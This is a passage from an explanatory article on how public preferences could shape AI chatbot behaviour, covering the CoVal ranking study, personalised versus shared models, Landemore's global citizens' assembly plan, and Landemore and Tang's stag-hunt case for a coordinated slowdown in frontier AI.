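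In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Given two answers, a person preferred the one with the higher CoVal score a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's overall ranking, putting about three quarters of pairs in the right order. The researchers calculated that ranking by averaging the positions people gave each answer, which is another Borda count.

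### One default or several

A company could avoid some of these disputes by giving different people different models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading language models. The narrow range of answers also limits what companies can learn by asking people to compare them, because raters can't choose an answer that no model has written.

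Halpern and colleagues describe several alternatives. Developers can train a small set of reward models that together match how people divide. If 51 people rank the answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A, one model could represent each group. The chatbot could then show both A and B, let users choose a model, or pick at random, giving A with a probability of 51 percent and B with 49 percent. Developers can also learn each user's preferences from a few comparisons, but people may then mostly hear what they already believe.

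Personal settings work well for matters that affect only the user, such as how warm or detailed an answer should be. They can't settle what a chatbot should do when its answer affects somebody else. In one CoVal prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The manager's settings would not include the preferences of the women who apply. Such cases need a shared rule, and somebody has to decide which cases it covers. OpenAI offers users different personalities but sets the limits itself.

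### Landemore's proposal for a global assembly

Landemore wants the public to help set these limits worldwide. Her plan has three stages. The first would use chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has more than a billion monthly users, to ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Language models would turn the replies into an interim draft within months. In the second stage, people would discuss the draft with one another online. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly with the power to change or replace the draft. The result would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

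She admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models' own values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. A model with such values might distort the first draft. The later stages could correct the draft, but only if they take place, and the first stage is by far the cheapest.

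In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, made a more specific proposal in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower progress in AI, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had agreed. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies and their governments are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, and chase hares only because they don't trust the others to stay.

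Suppose a country values a shared slowdown at 4, racing ahead at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. It should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang argue that reassurance can therefore achieve what would otherwise require force. Independent inspectors would check whether companies keep their promises, and a citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and governments, would act as a witness that all sides could believe. Patel and Wilson (2025) had earlier argued in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that such an assembly could bring public voices into AI policy.

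This argument works only if everyone prefers the shared slowdown. A government that values winning the race at 5 will keep racing even when it is certain that its rival has stopped, so a witness's assurance won't make it slow down. Governments may also distrust the assembly. A random sample of humanity would include about four Chinese members for every American, which the US government might find hard to accept.

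An assembly would also have to leave some decisions to others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, and that emergencies often require a faster response. The assembly could instead decide in advance what should trigger a pause and who may order one. Its members would then need a way to settle disagreements about where to set the trigger.
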